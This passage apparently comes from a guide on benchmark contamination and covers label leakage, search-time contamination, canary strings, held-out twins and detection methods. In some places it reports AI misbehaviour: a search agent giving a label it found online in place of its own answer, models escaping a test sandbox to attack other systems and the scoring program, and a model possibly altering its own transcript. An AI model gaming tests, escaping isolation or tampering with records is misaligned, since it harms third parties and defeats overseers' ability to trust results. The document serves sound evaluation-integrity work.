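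A simple comparison with the label can mark a correct free-form answer wrong, for example when the model writes "twenty-five past eleven" and the label is "11:25". Many maintainers therefore have a second model grade the answers. The grader needs the question, the answer and the label, so if it also runs on a developer's computers, that developer receives everything needed for the label to leak into training.

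### What researchers sent to ChatGPT

Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, estimated how much benchmark data reached OpenAI through researchers testing its models in ChatGPT's first year. They reviewed 212 papers that had tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 between late November 2022 and early October 2023. In 90 of them, the researchers had used the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI reserved the right to train on what people typed. These researchers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks.

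Test and development sets made up 5.6% of these samples, or roughly 260,000. About 94% came from datasets that were counted whole, in some cases because the paper using the dataset didn't say which part it had used. Most of the samples therefore can't be identified as test items. The total is an estimate of what OpenAI could have trained on, and nobody outside the company knows how much it used. Users could opt out, but when Balloccu and colleagues reviewed the papers, they found no sign that any of the researchers had.

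In several papers, researchers also sent labels, either in solved examples or because they used ChatGPT as a grader. Balloccu and colleagues consider this the worst case. In the other papers, researchers sent only questions, and questions alone did little to raise scores in most of the controlled experiments. But Balloccu and colleagues argue that these questions came with task instructions, which may make them better training material than plain web text. The questions are also hard to filter out, because they are inside prompts and sometimes deliberately reworded.

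### A promise not to train

Jacovi and colleagues' second strategy is to refuse to test a hosted model until its developer offers a way to exclude the test data from training. They argue that sending a test item to the model even once compromises that item for every later model from the company and its affiliates, and that the company often can't tell a test question from an ordinary one. They hoped refusals would push developers to offer exclusion, since developers want their models to appear in published comparisons.

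One maintainer alone has little such power, because few people read a leaderboard that omits the leading models. As a stopgap, Jacovi and colleagues suggest testing on cheap "single-use" items, such as part of the benchmark's training set or synthetic variants of its questions. The score is less reliable, but the maintainer can do without the items if they leak.

The strategy costs much less in 2026 than it did in 2023, at least with OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI has not trained on data sent to its API since March 2023 unless the customer opts in. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover its API, and a machine-written summary on ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms, describes them as ruling out training on customers' content. Personal accounts work differently at both companies:

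| How the test items are sent | When the developer may train on them |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | If the customer opts in |
| ChatGPT on a personal account | Depends on the user's settings, but never in a temporary chat |
| Anthropic's API | If the customer switches on "Development Partner Mode" |
| Claude on a Free, Pro or Max account | If the user allows it |

The exceptions are easy to trigger by accident. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that API customers can opt in to training by giving feedback in the Playground, a web page for trying out prompts. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* extends the rules for personal accounts to Claude Code, the company's programming agent, when someone uses it from such an account, so a researcher who tests the agent on a personal subscription doesn't get the protection that applies to the same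 model through the API. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the partner mode applies to everything the customer submits, so a colleague who enables it for another project could expose a benchmark.

A developer that doesn't train on test items may still store them. OpenAI keeps logs of API requests for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and longer if the law requires it. Files that a customer uploads, including those for OpenAI's evaluation tool, stay until the customer deletes them. OpenAI's Zero Data Retention option is available only to customers it approves, and it doesn't cover uploaded files or the evaluation tool. Maintainers who use that tool should delete the files afterwards, but it would be better to keep the labels on their own computers and score the answers there.

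Outsiders can't check whether a company keeps its promise not to train on submitted data. The company has a fairly strong incentive to keep it, because the same promise covers the confidential documents of paying businesses, which would care much more about a breach than benchmark researchers would. A more ordinary risk is that the terms change. When OpenAI introduced its exclusion in 2023, Jacovi and colleagues noted that it didn't cover data sent earlier. A maintainer should record which account was used for each test and which terms applied.

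### How QuArch protects its answers

*QUARCH* (Prakash, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark whose test program includes these precautions. QuArch has 2,671 questions about computer architecture, which is the design of processors, memory and the connections between them. A program can score the 1,547 multiple-choice questions. The other 1,124 need written answers, and a model grades those against the labels.

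Using a model as the grader seems reasonable, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the consensus of human experts on 89% of 925 answers, and the experts agreed with each other on 91%. But this method exposes each label to the grader nine times per tested model, because the model answers every question three times and the grader judges each answer three times.

Prakash and colleagues take four precautions:

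- **Gated access.** Users have to request the benchmark and accept its conditions.
- **Restricted graders.** The grading model must run on the user's own machines or through an API whose provider guarantees not to train on inputs. The official leaderboard uses Amazon's Bedrock service for this reason.
- **Encrypted labels.** The test program stores the labels in encrypted files and decrypts them only in the computer's memory. No readable copy is left on the disk for someone to upload by mistake along with the rest of a project.
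- **A private subset.** Prakash and colleagues hold back a representative part of the benchmark, and a model has to take that part too before it can appear on the leaderboard. A model that does much better on the public questions has probably trained on them.

A user who can run the test program can also make it print the labels, so the encryption protects more against carelessness than against cheating. None of the four precautions protects labels that were already public. Prakash and colleagues took some questions from university exams, some of which came from open course pages, and extracted the solutions from the same files. If the private subset includes such questions, a model could have trained on those too, and comparing public and private scores would not reveal it.

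### Keeping the label out of the request

A test program can also send a label to the tested model by mistake. The usual safeguard is to split the program in two. The first part reads the questions, writes the requests and saves the model's answers. The second part opens the labels only after the answers are saved.

In *Leakage-Resistant Evaluation of AI-Generated Database Specifications in Specification-Driven Migration*, Grynets, Fedorchuk and Lyashkevych (2026) found that this boundary had failed in their own benchmark. The benchmark consists of 494 short database programs, each with a written description, and the tested model has to say whether the description contains a defect and of what type. Each record's name revealed the answer, because the names of clean records included a word for "clean" and the other names included the exact type of defect. The researchers replaced the names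 with hashes of the input text and stopped sending record names to the model.

They then added two automatic tests of the boundary:

1. Put a unique marker in every label, run the benchmark, and search the requests, logs and output tables for the markers. None should appear.
2. Rewrite all the labels and run the benchmark again. The requests should be identical, byte for byte.

The two tests catch different faults. In the invented cases below, a faulty program sends the ferry item to a model.

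| Fault | Marker test | Rewriting test |
|---|---|---|
| The program pastes the label into the prompt | Finds it | Finds it |
| The program counts the characters in the label and adds "Answer in five characters" | Misses it | Finds it, if the new labels differ in length |
| The request includes the item's name, "ferry-fog-1125" | Misses it, unless names get markers too | Misses it, unless names change too |

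The rewriting test is more thorough because it detects anything the program works out from a label, while the marker test finds only copies. The last row is the fault that Grynets and colleagues had. To catch it, a maintainer has to treat every field the model doesn't need, including names, as a label, which their design does. They also check that the model's answers stay identical after the labels change. This check is less useful with a hosted model, which may give different answers to the same request.

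When a model does the grading, the requests sent to it have to contain the labels. The marker test then applies only to the requests sent to the tested model, and the program should log the two sets of requests separately.

A benchmark can pass both tests and still have labels that are easy to guess. In the benchmark by Grynets and colleagues, a rule that used only the length of the description predicted most labels. It scored 0.88 on balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on defective and clean records, while three language models scored between 0.81 and 0.89. No labels had leaked to the models, but a model could have scored about as well using length alone. The models also named the right type of defect in most cases, which the length rule can't do.

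### Models that look up the answer

All of this assumes the model has only what the maintainer sends it. Many models can now search the web during a test, and some find the test item there with its label. Han, Mankikar and colleagues named this search-time contamination in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). It is one form of the acquired leak, in which the model gets the answer without being trained on it.

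Han and colleagues tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPQA, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions written by experts. They logged every page the agents retrieved and looked for copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. The agents found copies for 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% of those in SimpleQA, and 2% to 4% of those in GPQA. In one case, an agent worked out an answer, detected that it differed from the label it had found, and gave the label instead.

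Questions with a copy online might simply be easier, so the researchers ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the formula *p*(*r* − *a*) gives 0.034 × 15, or about half a point on the whole of Humanity's Last Exam. Half a point wouldn't reverse the 2.2-point lead of OpenAI's o3 over its o4-mini, which Han and colleagues mention when arguing that even small effects can change a ranking.

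The true effect could well be larger, because the researchers recognised copies by their web addresses and so missed any copy on another site. They may also have counted a few pages wrongly, since for Humanity's Last Exam they searched for the letters "hle", which also occur in "athlete". When they limited the agents to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA dropped. Copies on newer pages would explain the drop, but so would legitimate information on newer pages.

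Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA both require users to request access, and both carry canary strings. Third parties who had access re-uploaded the questions without access restrictions, and some removed the canary strings first.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for answers on websites beyond Hugging Face. They ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, on six medical tests and had another model judge whether each page the agent retrieved gave the answer to the question. The shares in the third column are calculated from their counts.

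| Benchmark | Questions | Answer found online | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.4% | 40.6% |

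MedMCQA's questions come from medical entrance exams, which many study sites reprint. When the agent found a leaked answer to one of these questions, it was right 97.5% of the time. If those questions are no harder than the rest, copied answers account for at most 6 of the 15 points that search added, because the agent would have answered some of those questions correctly by searching without the leaks. On MedXpertQA, search added 12 points although the agent found leaked answers to fewer than 1% of the questions, so nearly all of that gain must have come from something else.

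Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%, but this may overstate the effect. The figure matches the gap on Humanity's Last Exam between the score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and the score on questions for which no search returned a link to a benchmark or exam site (20.8%). But the agent found actual answers to only three of the 149 questions, which can add at most two points. The rest of the gap may reflect a difference in difficulty between the two groups. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent scored higher on questions without such links than on the full set.

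The amount of leakage also depends heavily on the agent. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions, while Tongyi did so for 2.7% of the full set. Han and colleagues found that agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page in 2025, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's previews. A maintainer therefore can't permanently certify a benchmark as safe from this kind of leak. Angulo and colleagues conclude that whoever runs the test has to report on leakage with each score.

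### Restricting what the model can reach

Neither an encrypted archive with a published password nor a licence stops an agent that can open web pages and run commands. The maintainer could tell the model not to look for answers, but Angulo and colleagues don't count this as a control, because the test would then depend on the model obeying.

Restricting network access is the most effective control. If a benchmark doesn't measure search, evaluators can switch search off. Han and colleagues point out that tests such as Humanity's Last Exam were never meant to measure search, and recommend purpose-built benchmarks for agents that browse.

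Those tests require at least partial web access. Blocking Hugging Face helps, but it doesn't block the study sites that reprint medical exams. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using several layers of filters and checking the pages an agent retrieves for the exact text of test questions. It would be stricter to run that check before the agent sees the page. Web access can also leak test data, because an agent that pastes the ferry question into a search engine has shown it to another company. OpenAI warns API customers that outside services handle the data they receive under their own policies.

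**Removing solutions from the test environment** matters most for agents that work with files. Programmers store a project's full history with its files. If the maintainer of a software-repair test copies the whole history, it may include the later fix, which the agent can then read without a network connection. Angulo and colleagues cite *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta and colleagues, 2026), in which scores fell once agents could no longer see later changes. Answers can also be in configuration files or in leftovers from an earlier run. The maintainer should delete all of these and keep the labels and the scoring program on a separate machine.

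**Reviewing transcripts** catches leaks that the other controls miss. A transcript records the agent's searches, the pages it opened and the commands it ran, so a reviewer can see whether the agent worked out an answer or looked it up. Models can do much of the reading. On Medbullets, Wang and colleagues' model judge found 83% of the leaks that people had confirmed and raised no false alarms.

Both research groups want testers to publish these transcripts so that outsiders can check them. But a transcript of a contaminated run contains the question and its label in plain text. Han and colleagues warn that shared logs can spread a benchmark, yet they released their complete logs after blacking out the answers in their paper's examples. Testers could instead share transcripts on request, or remove the passages that match test items before publishing.

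Isolation can fail against a capable model. In July 2026, models broke out of their test environment during an OpenAI evaluation of hacking ability and got into other organisations' systems. According to Angulo and colleagues, OpenAI first said that the models had reached an answer key, but an independent investigation concluded that the attack was aimed at the scoring program instead. OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the models' safety settings for the test, and one incident isn't enough to tell how often this happens. Still, a maintainer can't treat a sealed environment as proof that no answer got in. A model that gets out may also be able to alter its own transcript, so the record of network traffic should be kept on a machine that the model can't reach.

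## How can a maintainer find a leak, and what then?

Any precaution can fail to keep labels out of training data, so a maintainer also needs a way to detect leaks. Most developers keep their training data private, so the maintainer mostly has to look for traces of the test items in the finished model. The best tests for these traces depend on something the maintainer did before releasing the benchmark.

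### Canary strings

Canary strings came into use with BIG-bench in 2022. As *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) explains, each BIG-bench task contains one so that people can later check whether a model was trained on the benchmark. Developers can also filter out the benchmark's files with one exact search for the string. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a forum post, many later benchmarks used a longer string that contains BIG-bench's, so that a filter for the original would catch their files too.

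The test for a finished model goes back to work on privacy. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) proposed that developers insert random sequences into their own training data and check whether the model then finds them more predictable than similar sequences they never inserted. A benchmark maintainer can do much the same:

1. Generate 999 random strings in the same format as the canary string, and keep them private.
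2. Measure the model's perplexity on all 1,000 strings.
3. Rank the strings from most to least predictable.

If the model never trained on the canary string, every string is equally likely to rank first, so the real one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. To run the test, the maintainer needs the probabilities that the model assigns to a chosen text, which many commercial services don't provide. Without them, the maintainer can ask the model to recite the string.

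A model may recite a canary string with small mistakes, so *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents discriminate, looks first for an exact copy and then for a near match. It measures similarity as 1 − (edits needed / length), so a copy of its 28-character string with one wrong character scores 0.96. But 22 of those characters are the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and two hyphens. A model that guesses this naming pattern but gets the last six characters wrong still scores 0.79 without having seen the string. Only those six characters are evidence that a model has seen it, so a canary string should be long and random throughout.

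*AgentFairBench* uses the same string in its public files and on every private item. The reasoning is that if a developer never had access to the public files and its model still recites the string, the private items must have leaked. But nobody outside the company could establish that it never had access to files on the open web. It would be simpler to use one string for the public files and another for the private items. Similarly, when a string extends BIG-bench's, the shared part is good for filtering, but only the new part can show that a model trained on this particular benchmark.

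A positive result shows that the model trained on some document containing the string. That document may not have been a test file, because people also put canary strings in blog posts about AI evaluation. The next step is to ask the model to reproduce the test items. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) relays the results of a test in which the base version of GPT-4 recited large parts of the code for 4 of 19 benchmark tasks. It couldn't have learned that code from the string alone.

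Adding the label to such a request can make the result more informative. In examples from *Time Travel in LLMs* (2023), a model received a label and the beginning of a test item, and had to write the rest. It reproduced the original text exactly when the label was correct, but wrote something else when the label was wrong. This suggests that the model had learned the text and the label as a pair, although a few chosen examples can't show how often that happens.

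A negative result shows very little, because paraphrases, translations and some re-uploaded copies lack the string. A developer who filters for the string removes the documents that would have taught it to the model, but leaves in any copies without it. The model then passes the test even if it trained on those copies.

Not all developers filter for canary strings. The forum post reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have all reproduced the BIG-bench string. Dave Orr has confirmed that Google doesn't filter for canary strings; it uses other methods to remove benchmark data. Anthropic's public statements often imply that it does filter for them, so it's unclear how the string got into its models.

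The post calls Google's approach weaker because it misses benchmarks that nobody at Google thought to exclude. In the comments, someone with direct knowledge of Gemini replies that the approach is stronger because it searches for the questions and so catches copies that lack the canary string. Both points are fair, and they concern different leaks. A developer can run both filters with little extra work, and the commenter would also prefer that.

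### Holding back a random part

A matched twin is a second set of items that the maintainer keeps private and that is as similar as possible to the published set. The easiest way to get one is to write all the items first, divide them at random, and publish only one part. A model that does much better on the published part than on the private part has probably trained on the published part. The same comparison can be made with QuArch's private subset.

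Suppose each part has 1,000 items, and a model scores 85% on the published part and 80% on the private one. To see whether luck could explain the gap, divide it by its standard error:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two scores, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items, and s is the score on all items together, 0.825. The standard error is √(0.825 × 0.175 × 0.002) = 0.017, so z is 0.05 / 0.017, or about 2.9. A clean model would show a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 3 times in 1,000.

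The same scores on 100 items in each part would give a z of only 0.9, well below the usual threshold of 1.96. Even with 1,000 items in each part, a gap has to exceed about 3.3 points to pass that threshold. If the model gets every leaked item right and 80% of the rest, a 5-point gap means that about a quarter of the published items leaked. A leak of a tenth of them would add 2 points and would usually go unnoticed. Someone who tests 40 clean models should also expect about two to pass the threshold by chance.

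Despite these limits, this is probably the most useful test a maintainer can set up. It doesn't depend on how the items leaked, so it can catch paraphrases and translations that contain no canary string. It requires only the model's answers. If there is a leak, the maintainer can report the score on the private part instead of the inflated one.

A twin can't reveal a derivative or distributional leak, because a public source page or a shared pattern helps a model answer questions in both the public and private parts. The private part can also leak over time as maintainers test hosted models on it.

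The random split makes the two parts comparable by design. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) says that someone who reads only the items should be unable to guess which part they came from. Items written in different years usually fail this test. Braun cites a study in which a program with no access to the model could often tell "seen" texts from "unseen" ones, because the two sets came from different periods and differed in topic and style. Most existing benchmarks have no twin that passes this test.

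### GSM1k, a twin made afterwards

GSM8K had no twin until 2024, when Scale AI made one, GSM1k, by commissioning new grade-school mathematics problems. It matched them to the originals on how many people solve them, how many steps the solution takes, and how large the answers are. It didn't release the new problems, to keep them from leaking too. *AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) cites the results as evidence that some models had overfitted to GSM8K, meaning they did better on its problems than their general ability would explain.

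The items in a twin made afterwards may always be harder than the originals in some way that nobody measured. For example, two problems can need the same number of steps but differ in how confusing their wording is. Comparing several models partly addresses this. If the new items are simply harder, the scores of all models of similar ability should drop by about the same amount, whereas a leak affects only the models that trained on it.

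Making a twin later also costs more than holding questions back at release. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* puts the cost of GPQA's 448 expert-written questions at over $120,000, or more than $260 each. Holding some of them back would have added no cost, though it would have left a smaller public test.

### What happens when a wrong label is corrected

Most benchmarks contain some wrong labels, which can help to expose memorisation. After someone corrects a label, a model that works out its answers should match the corrected label more often than it matched the old one, while a model that memorised the old label will keep giving it and be marked wrong.

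*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to a benchmark in which the model chooses the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. For example, in a sentence about the past week's talks, the label for "week" was corrected from seven days beginning on a Sunday to any seven days in a row. Three professional lexicographers reviewed 363 of the 4,917 items, and a label changed only if at least two of them independently agreed on another sense. They changed 211 labels and removed 56 items.

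After the corrections, GPT-5.5 gained 190 items and lost 5. Claude Fable 5 gained 177 and lost 17. ConSeC, an older system built for this task, gained 113 and lost 79. Philippov and colleagues take this as evidence that the leading models hadn't memorised the published labels.

The result for GPT-5.5 is close to circular. An item went to the lexicographers only if at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 disputed its label, so if the model had memorised a wrong label and repeated it, the item would almost certainly have stayed out of the review. Claude Fable 5 was not used in the selection, so its result is better evidence. But the leading models tend to choose the same answers, so Claude is likely to reject a label that GPT-5.5 rejects. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge that the selection favours such models, and describe their result as evidence, not proof.

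A maintainer can avoid the problem by having experts review a random sample of items, chosen without any model. The kind of mistake they find also matters, because a few typing errors can be stronger evidence of a leak than many debatable labels. Suppose the label for the ferry item had been 11:05, because its author forgot the delay in fog. A model that answers 11:05 may have memorised the label, or it may have overlooked the fog too. If the label had been 11:52, a typing error for 11:25, no plausible calculation would lead to it, and a model that gives that answer has very likely trained on the label.

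### Does the model know the order of the items?

Oren and colleagues published another test in 2023, which uses the order of the items in the benchmark file. If that order is arbitrary, a clean model should not systematically assign it a higher probability than other orders. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to the file in its published order and in, say, 99 random orders. A clean model would have a 1 in 100 chance of ranking the published order first. This is the same logic as ranking canary strings, but the maintainer doesn't need to have planted anything.

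The published order has to be random. If the file runs from easy to hard or groups items by topic, a model that never trained on the file may still assign that order a higher probability, because it makes the text easier to predict. Shuffling the items before release prevents this.

As Braun points out, the test detects that a model trained on the file as a whole. It misses paraphrases, copies in a different format, and items that reached the training data one at a time. It would probably detect training in a model like ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which recited HumanEval's exercises in sequence, but not in one that picked up the same exercises from scattered forum posts. The test also requires access to the model's probabilities.

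### Leaks too faint to detect

Other detectors try to judge each item separately, for example by checking whether the model assigns its text an unusually high probability. They do poorly when an item appeared only once or twice in the training data. Braun cites a large comparison on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters in which such methods barely beat chance.

Looking inside the model has helped little so far. One group trained a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise familiar items from the model's internal activity. On models that had trained on leaked items once or twice, it ranked a leaked item above a clean one 54.0% and 51.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Braun developed a more careful version and tested it on deliberately contaminated models. One result looked significant, with a p-value of 0.0075, but this rose to 0.0745 when Braun accounted for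 uncertainty in the correction for differences between the two sets of texts. With that change, the method detected no contamination in any of the models.

These failures matter less because a leak that these tests miss often doesn't raise the score much, at least in small models like those Schaeffer and colleagues studied. It is also much easier to detect a leak by combining weak signals from a thousand items than by judging a single item. A maintainer should therefore run these tests on the benchmark as a whole, and not use them to decide whether individual items have leaked.

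Deleting the items that a detector flags is therefore a risky way to repair a benchmark. Suppose 400 of 1,000 items leaked, and a detector flags 62.7% of the leaked items and 1.2% of the clean ones, the rates that one detector achieved on GSM8K. Deleting the flagged items leaves 742, of which 149 are leaked. The leaked share has fallen from 40% to 20%, and the test is no longer the one that earlier models took.

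### Twenty ways to rewrite a leaked test

The usual alternative to deletion is to rewrite the items so that a memorised answer no longer helps. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* compared 20 ways of doing this on five benchmarks and ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. Sixteen keep the meaning of the question, for example by replacing words with synonyms, translating it, or shuffling the answer options. The other four have a language model write a new question based on the old one.

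The researchers deliberately contaminated each model in two ways. In the mild version, they mixed the benchmark with 20,000 ordinary training examples and went through the mixture once. In the intensive version, they trained on the benchmark alone three times. They then compared results question by question, using two measures:

fidelity = share of questions on which the clean model gets the same result (right or wrong) in the old and new versions

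resistance = share of questions in the new version on which the model gets the same result before and after contamination

Average accuracy can stay the same even when a rewrite changes which questions a model gets right. Suppose a clean model gets questions 1 and 2 of five right in the original, and questions 4 and 5 right after the rewrite. Its accuracy is 40% both times, but only question 3 has the same result, so fidelity is 0.2. The rewritten test probably measures something else. An unchanged test has a fidelity of 1 by definition, so a useful rewrite has to raise resistance without losing much fidelity. The table gives some MMLU results, averaged over the ten models.

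| Change to the test | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.855 |
| Four edits combined (ITD) | 0.836 | 0.899 | 0.877 |
| Six edits combined (MPA) | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New question that requires analysis | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

No strategy was significantly more resistant on all five benchmarks than leaving the test unchanged. The light edits did almost nothing. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that a model trained on paraphrases does well on the original items, though here the model was trained on the originals and tested on the edited versions. The heavier combinations of edits helped on some benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

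The four strategies that write new questions are somewhat better than the headline finding suggests. The researchers could test them on only two benchmarks, MMLU and the science test ARC-Challenge, but all four did better than the unchanged test on both. They did worse on fidelity, which is a serious fault only if the maintainer presents the result as the same test. If the maintainer gives the new test its own name, the bigger worry is whether the machine-written questions and labels are correct.

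Heavy edits can also accidentally make a label wrong. One TruthfulQA question asks at what age people can vote. The six-edit method added a paragraph of background and restricted the question to the United States, which made the original answer wrong. An expert would have to check every item after such a rewrite, and that removes much of the saving.

Two features of the study make its results harder to interpret. The researchers counted a model as clean if three detectors found nothing, but detectors of this kind miss light exposure. Resistance also falls when training on the benchmark teaches a model a real skill, such as how to approach the questions, so a low value isn't always due to memorisation. Neither problem is likely to explain why synonyms and typing errors made so little difference.

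### Correcting for a leak during the test

The four-edit strategy in the table comes from *Inference-Time Decontamination* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), which reported better results with it. The paper's method rewrites only the items that a particular model seems to have memorised. A detector looks at the words in each item that the model rates least likely. If the model predicts even those easily, GPT-4 rewrites the item and the detector checks it again, for up to three rounds. For GSM8K, the rewrite changes the story and keeps the numbers and the answer. For MMLU, it rewords the question and options.

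Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on half of each test. They report that their method cut the inflated accuracy by 22.9% on GSM8K and 19.0% on MMLU, but these are relative changes. Comparing with the half that didn't leak is more informative:

| Benchmark | Leaked half | After rewriting flagged items | After rewriting every item | Half that did not leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 40.1% | 30.9% | 28.8% | 18.6% |
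| MMLU (sample) | 87.5% | 70.9% | 61.3% | 53.6% |

The leak inflated scores on GSM8K by 21.5 points, and the method removed 9.2 of them. On MMLU, it removed 16.6 of 33.9 points. That is a little under half of the inflation, and some remained even after every item was rewritten. In GSM8K, the unchanged numbers may be enough for the model to recognise the problem.

The method also lowered the MMLU scores of two released models, Phi-3 by 6.7% and Mistral by 3.6%. Nobody knows how much of these tests the two models had trained on, so the drops could reflect memorised answers or harder wording.

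*When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026) tested the same method on more heavily contaminated models and found that it barely helped. Llama 3 8B scored 98.6% on leaked TruthfulQA items and 94.3% after the rewriting, while a clean version of the model scored 47.4%.

Their own method, DeconIEP, changes how the model processes a question without changing the wording. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers. DeconIEP adds small changes to those numbers, and a small network learns which changes make the model's answers resemble those of a reference model with less exposure to the test. The reference is usually the base model that the developer fine-tuned to produce the model under test. DeconIEP lowered the score on the leaked TruthfulQA items to 53.6%, about 6 points above the clean version's score. It did less well on leaked MMLU items, lowering the score from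 92.1% to 74.1%, compared with 57.6% for the clean version. On tests that hadn't leaked, it lowered Llama 3's scores by between 3 and 4 points.

These numbers are good, but it's unclear whether they measure the removal of contamination. The method pushes the model towards the base model's answers. In the experiments, the clean version was that same base model after some general fine-tuning, so imitating the base would also produce a score close to the clean one. The method might also remove any real improvements a developer made during fine-tuning. It requires the model's weights, which rules out most leading commercial models. For now, both methods are better suited to research on contamination than to publishing corrected scores.

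### Questions about facts that have just changed

Wu and colleagues replace the questions instead of repairing them. Their program, AntiLeakBench, looks for facts that changed after a model's training data ended:

1. It searches Wikidata, a public database of facts with start and end dates, for an entry that changed after the cut-off. For example, Lionel Messi's team changed from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami in July 2023.
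2. It finds a version of the relevant Wikipedia article from after the change, and checks that the summary mentions both Messi and the new team.
3. It writes a question from a template, with the article as the supplied context and the new team as the label.

Harder versions ask questions that link several facts, such as who coaches the team Messi plays for, or hide the article among unrelated ones. No person has to write anything, so a maintainer can produce a new test for each new model by downloading the latest database. When people checked samples of the simple questions, they judged 96.7% of the answers and 97.3% of the articles correct.

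Most of the 12 models in the study did worse on facts from after their training cut-off. In the multiple-choice version, Mistral-Nemo's share of correct answers fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, while its share of outdated answers rose from 6.4% to 13.3%. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination had inflated the scores on older facts. Contamination explains part of the gap, since a model that already knows the answer doesn't need the article. But the rise in outdated answers suggests a second cause. For newer facts, the article contradicts what the model learned, and some models answer from memory instead, as they do with counterfactual passages. The older questions may therefore be too easy for measuring reading ability, and the newer ones too hard.

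Wu and colleagues call their test strictly contamination-free, but this is true of the labels only if the cut-off date is right. News of a transfer can appear weeks before it takes effect, and developers often use newer data in the later stages of training. The protection also ends when the next model trains on the same Wikipedia articles. The method suits questions about who holds which position or plays for which team, but it can't replace a leaked test of mathematics or programming. It doesn't contradict the study of 20 strategies, because that study tried to save existing questions. Questions about new facts work better than reworded old questions while the facts are still new.

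### After a confirmed leak

One significant gap between two scores is a reason to investigate. A leak is confirmed when, for example, a model reproduces private items with their labels, or someone finds the answer file on a public website.

The maintainer should then announce the leak, stating when the items became available, how they got out, which items they were, and what the evidence is. The date matters most to readers because it lets them work out which models could have trained on the items. The announcement should identify the items only by number, because including their text or labels would spread them further.

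On the leaderboard, the maintainer can mark the scores of every model whose training may have continued after that date. It's better to keep these scores visible than to delete them, and to show the model's score on the private part of the benchmark, if there is one, next to each. The mark should mean only that the items could have been in the training data, since an accusation of cheating needs separate evidence.

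If only a few known items leaked, the maintainer can drop them and recalculate every model's score from saved answers, without running the models again. Philippov and colleagues, for example, keep the models' raw responses and can score them against any version of the labels. If nobody can tell which items leaked, the maintainer has to stop using the whole published part for scoring, though it can still serve as practice material.

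The private part can then become the main test, but publishing all of it would leave the maintainer without a private twin to compare it with. If the maintainer publishes 500 of the 1,000 private items and keeps the other 500, a 5-point gap gives a z value of 2.1 instead of 2.9. The maintainer can avoid this gradual loss by writing replacement items in advance.

Each change to the items or labels should produce a new version with its own number. Philippov and colleagues freeze each release of their dataset, publish a hash of it, and plan to issue any later corrections as version 2. Their leaderboard also records the exact model and test date for every score. In their results, correcting the labels raised GPT-5.5's score by 3.8 points and ConSeC's by 0.7, although neither system had changed. Anyone comparing scores from before and after the corrections could mistake that difference for progress.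 To relate scores on two versions, a maintainer can run the same models on both, including some whose training ended before the leak, because the leaked items can't explain a difference in those models' scores.
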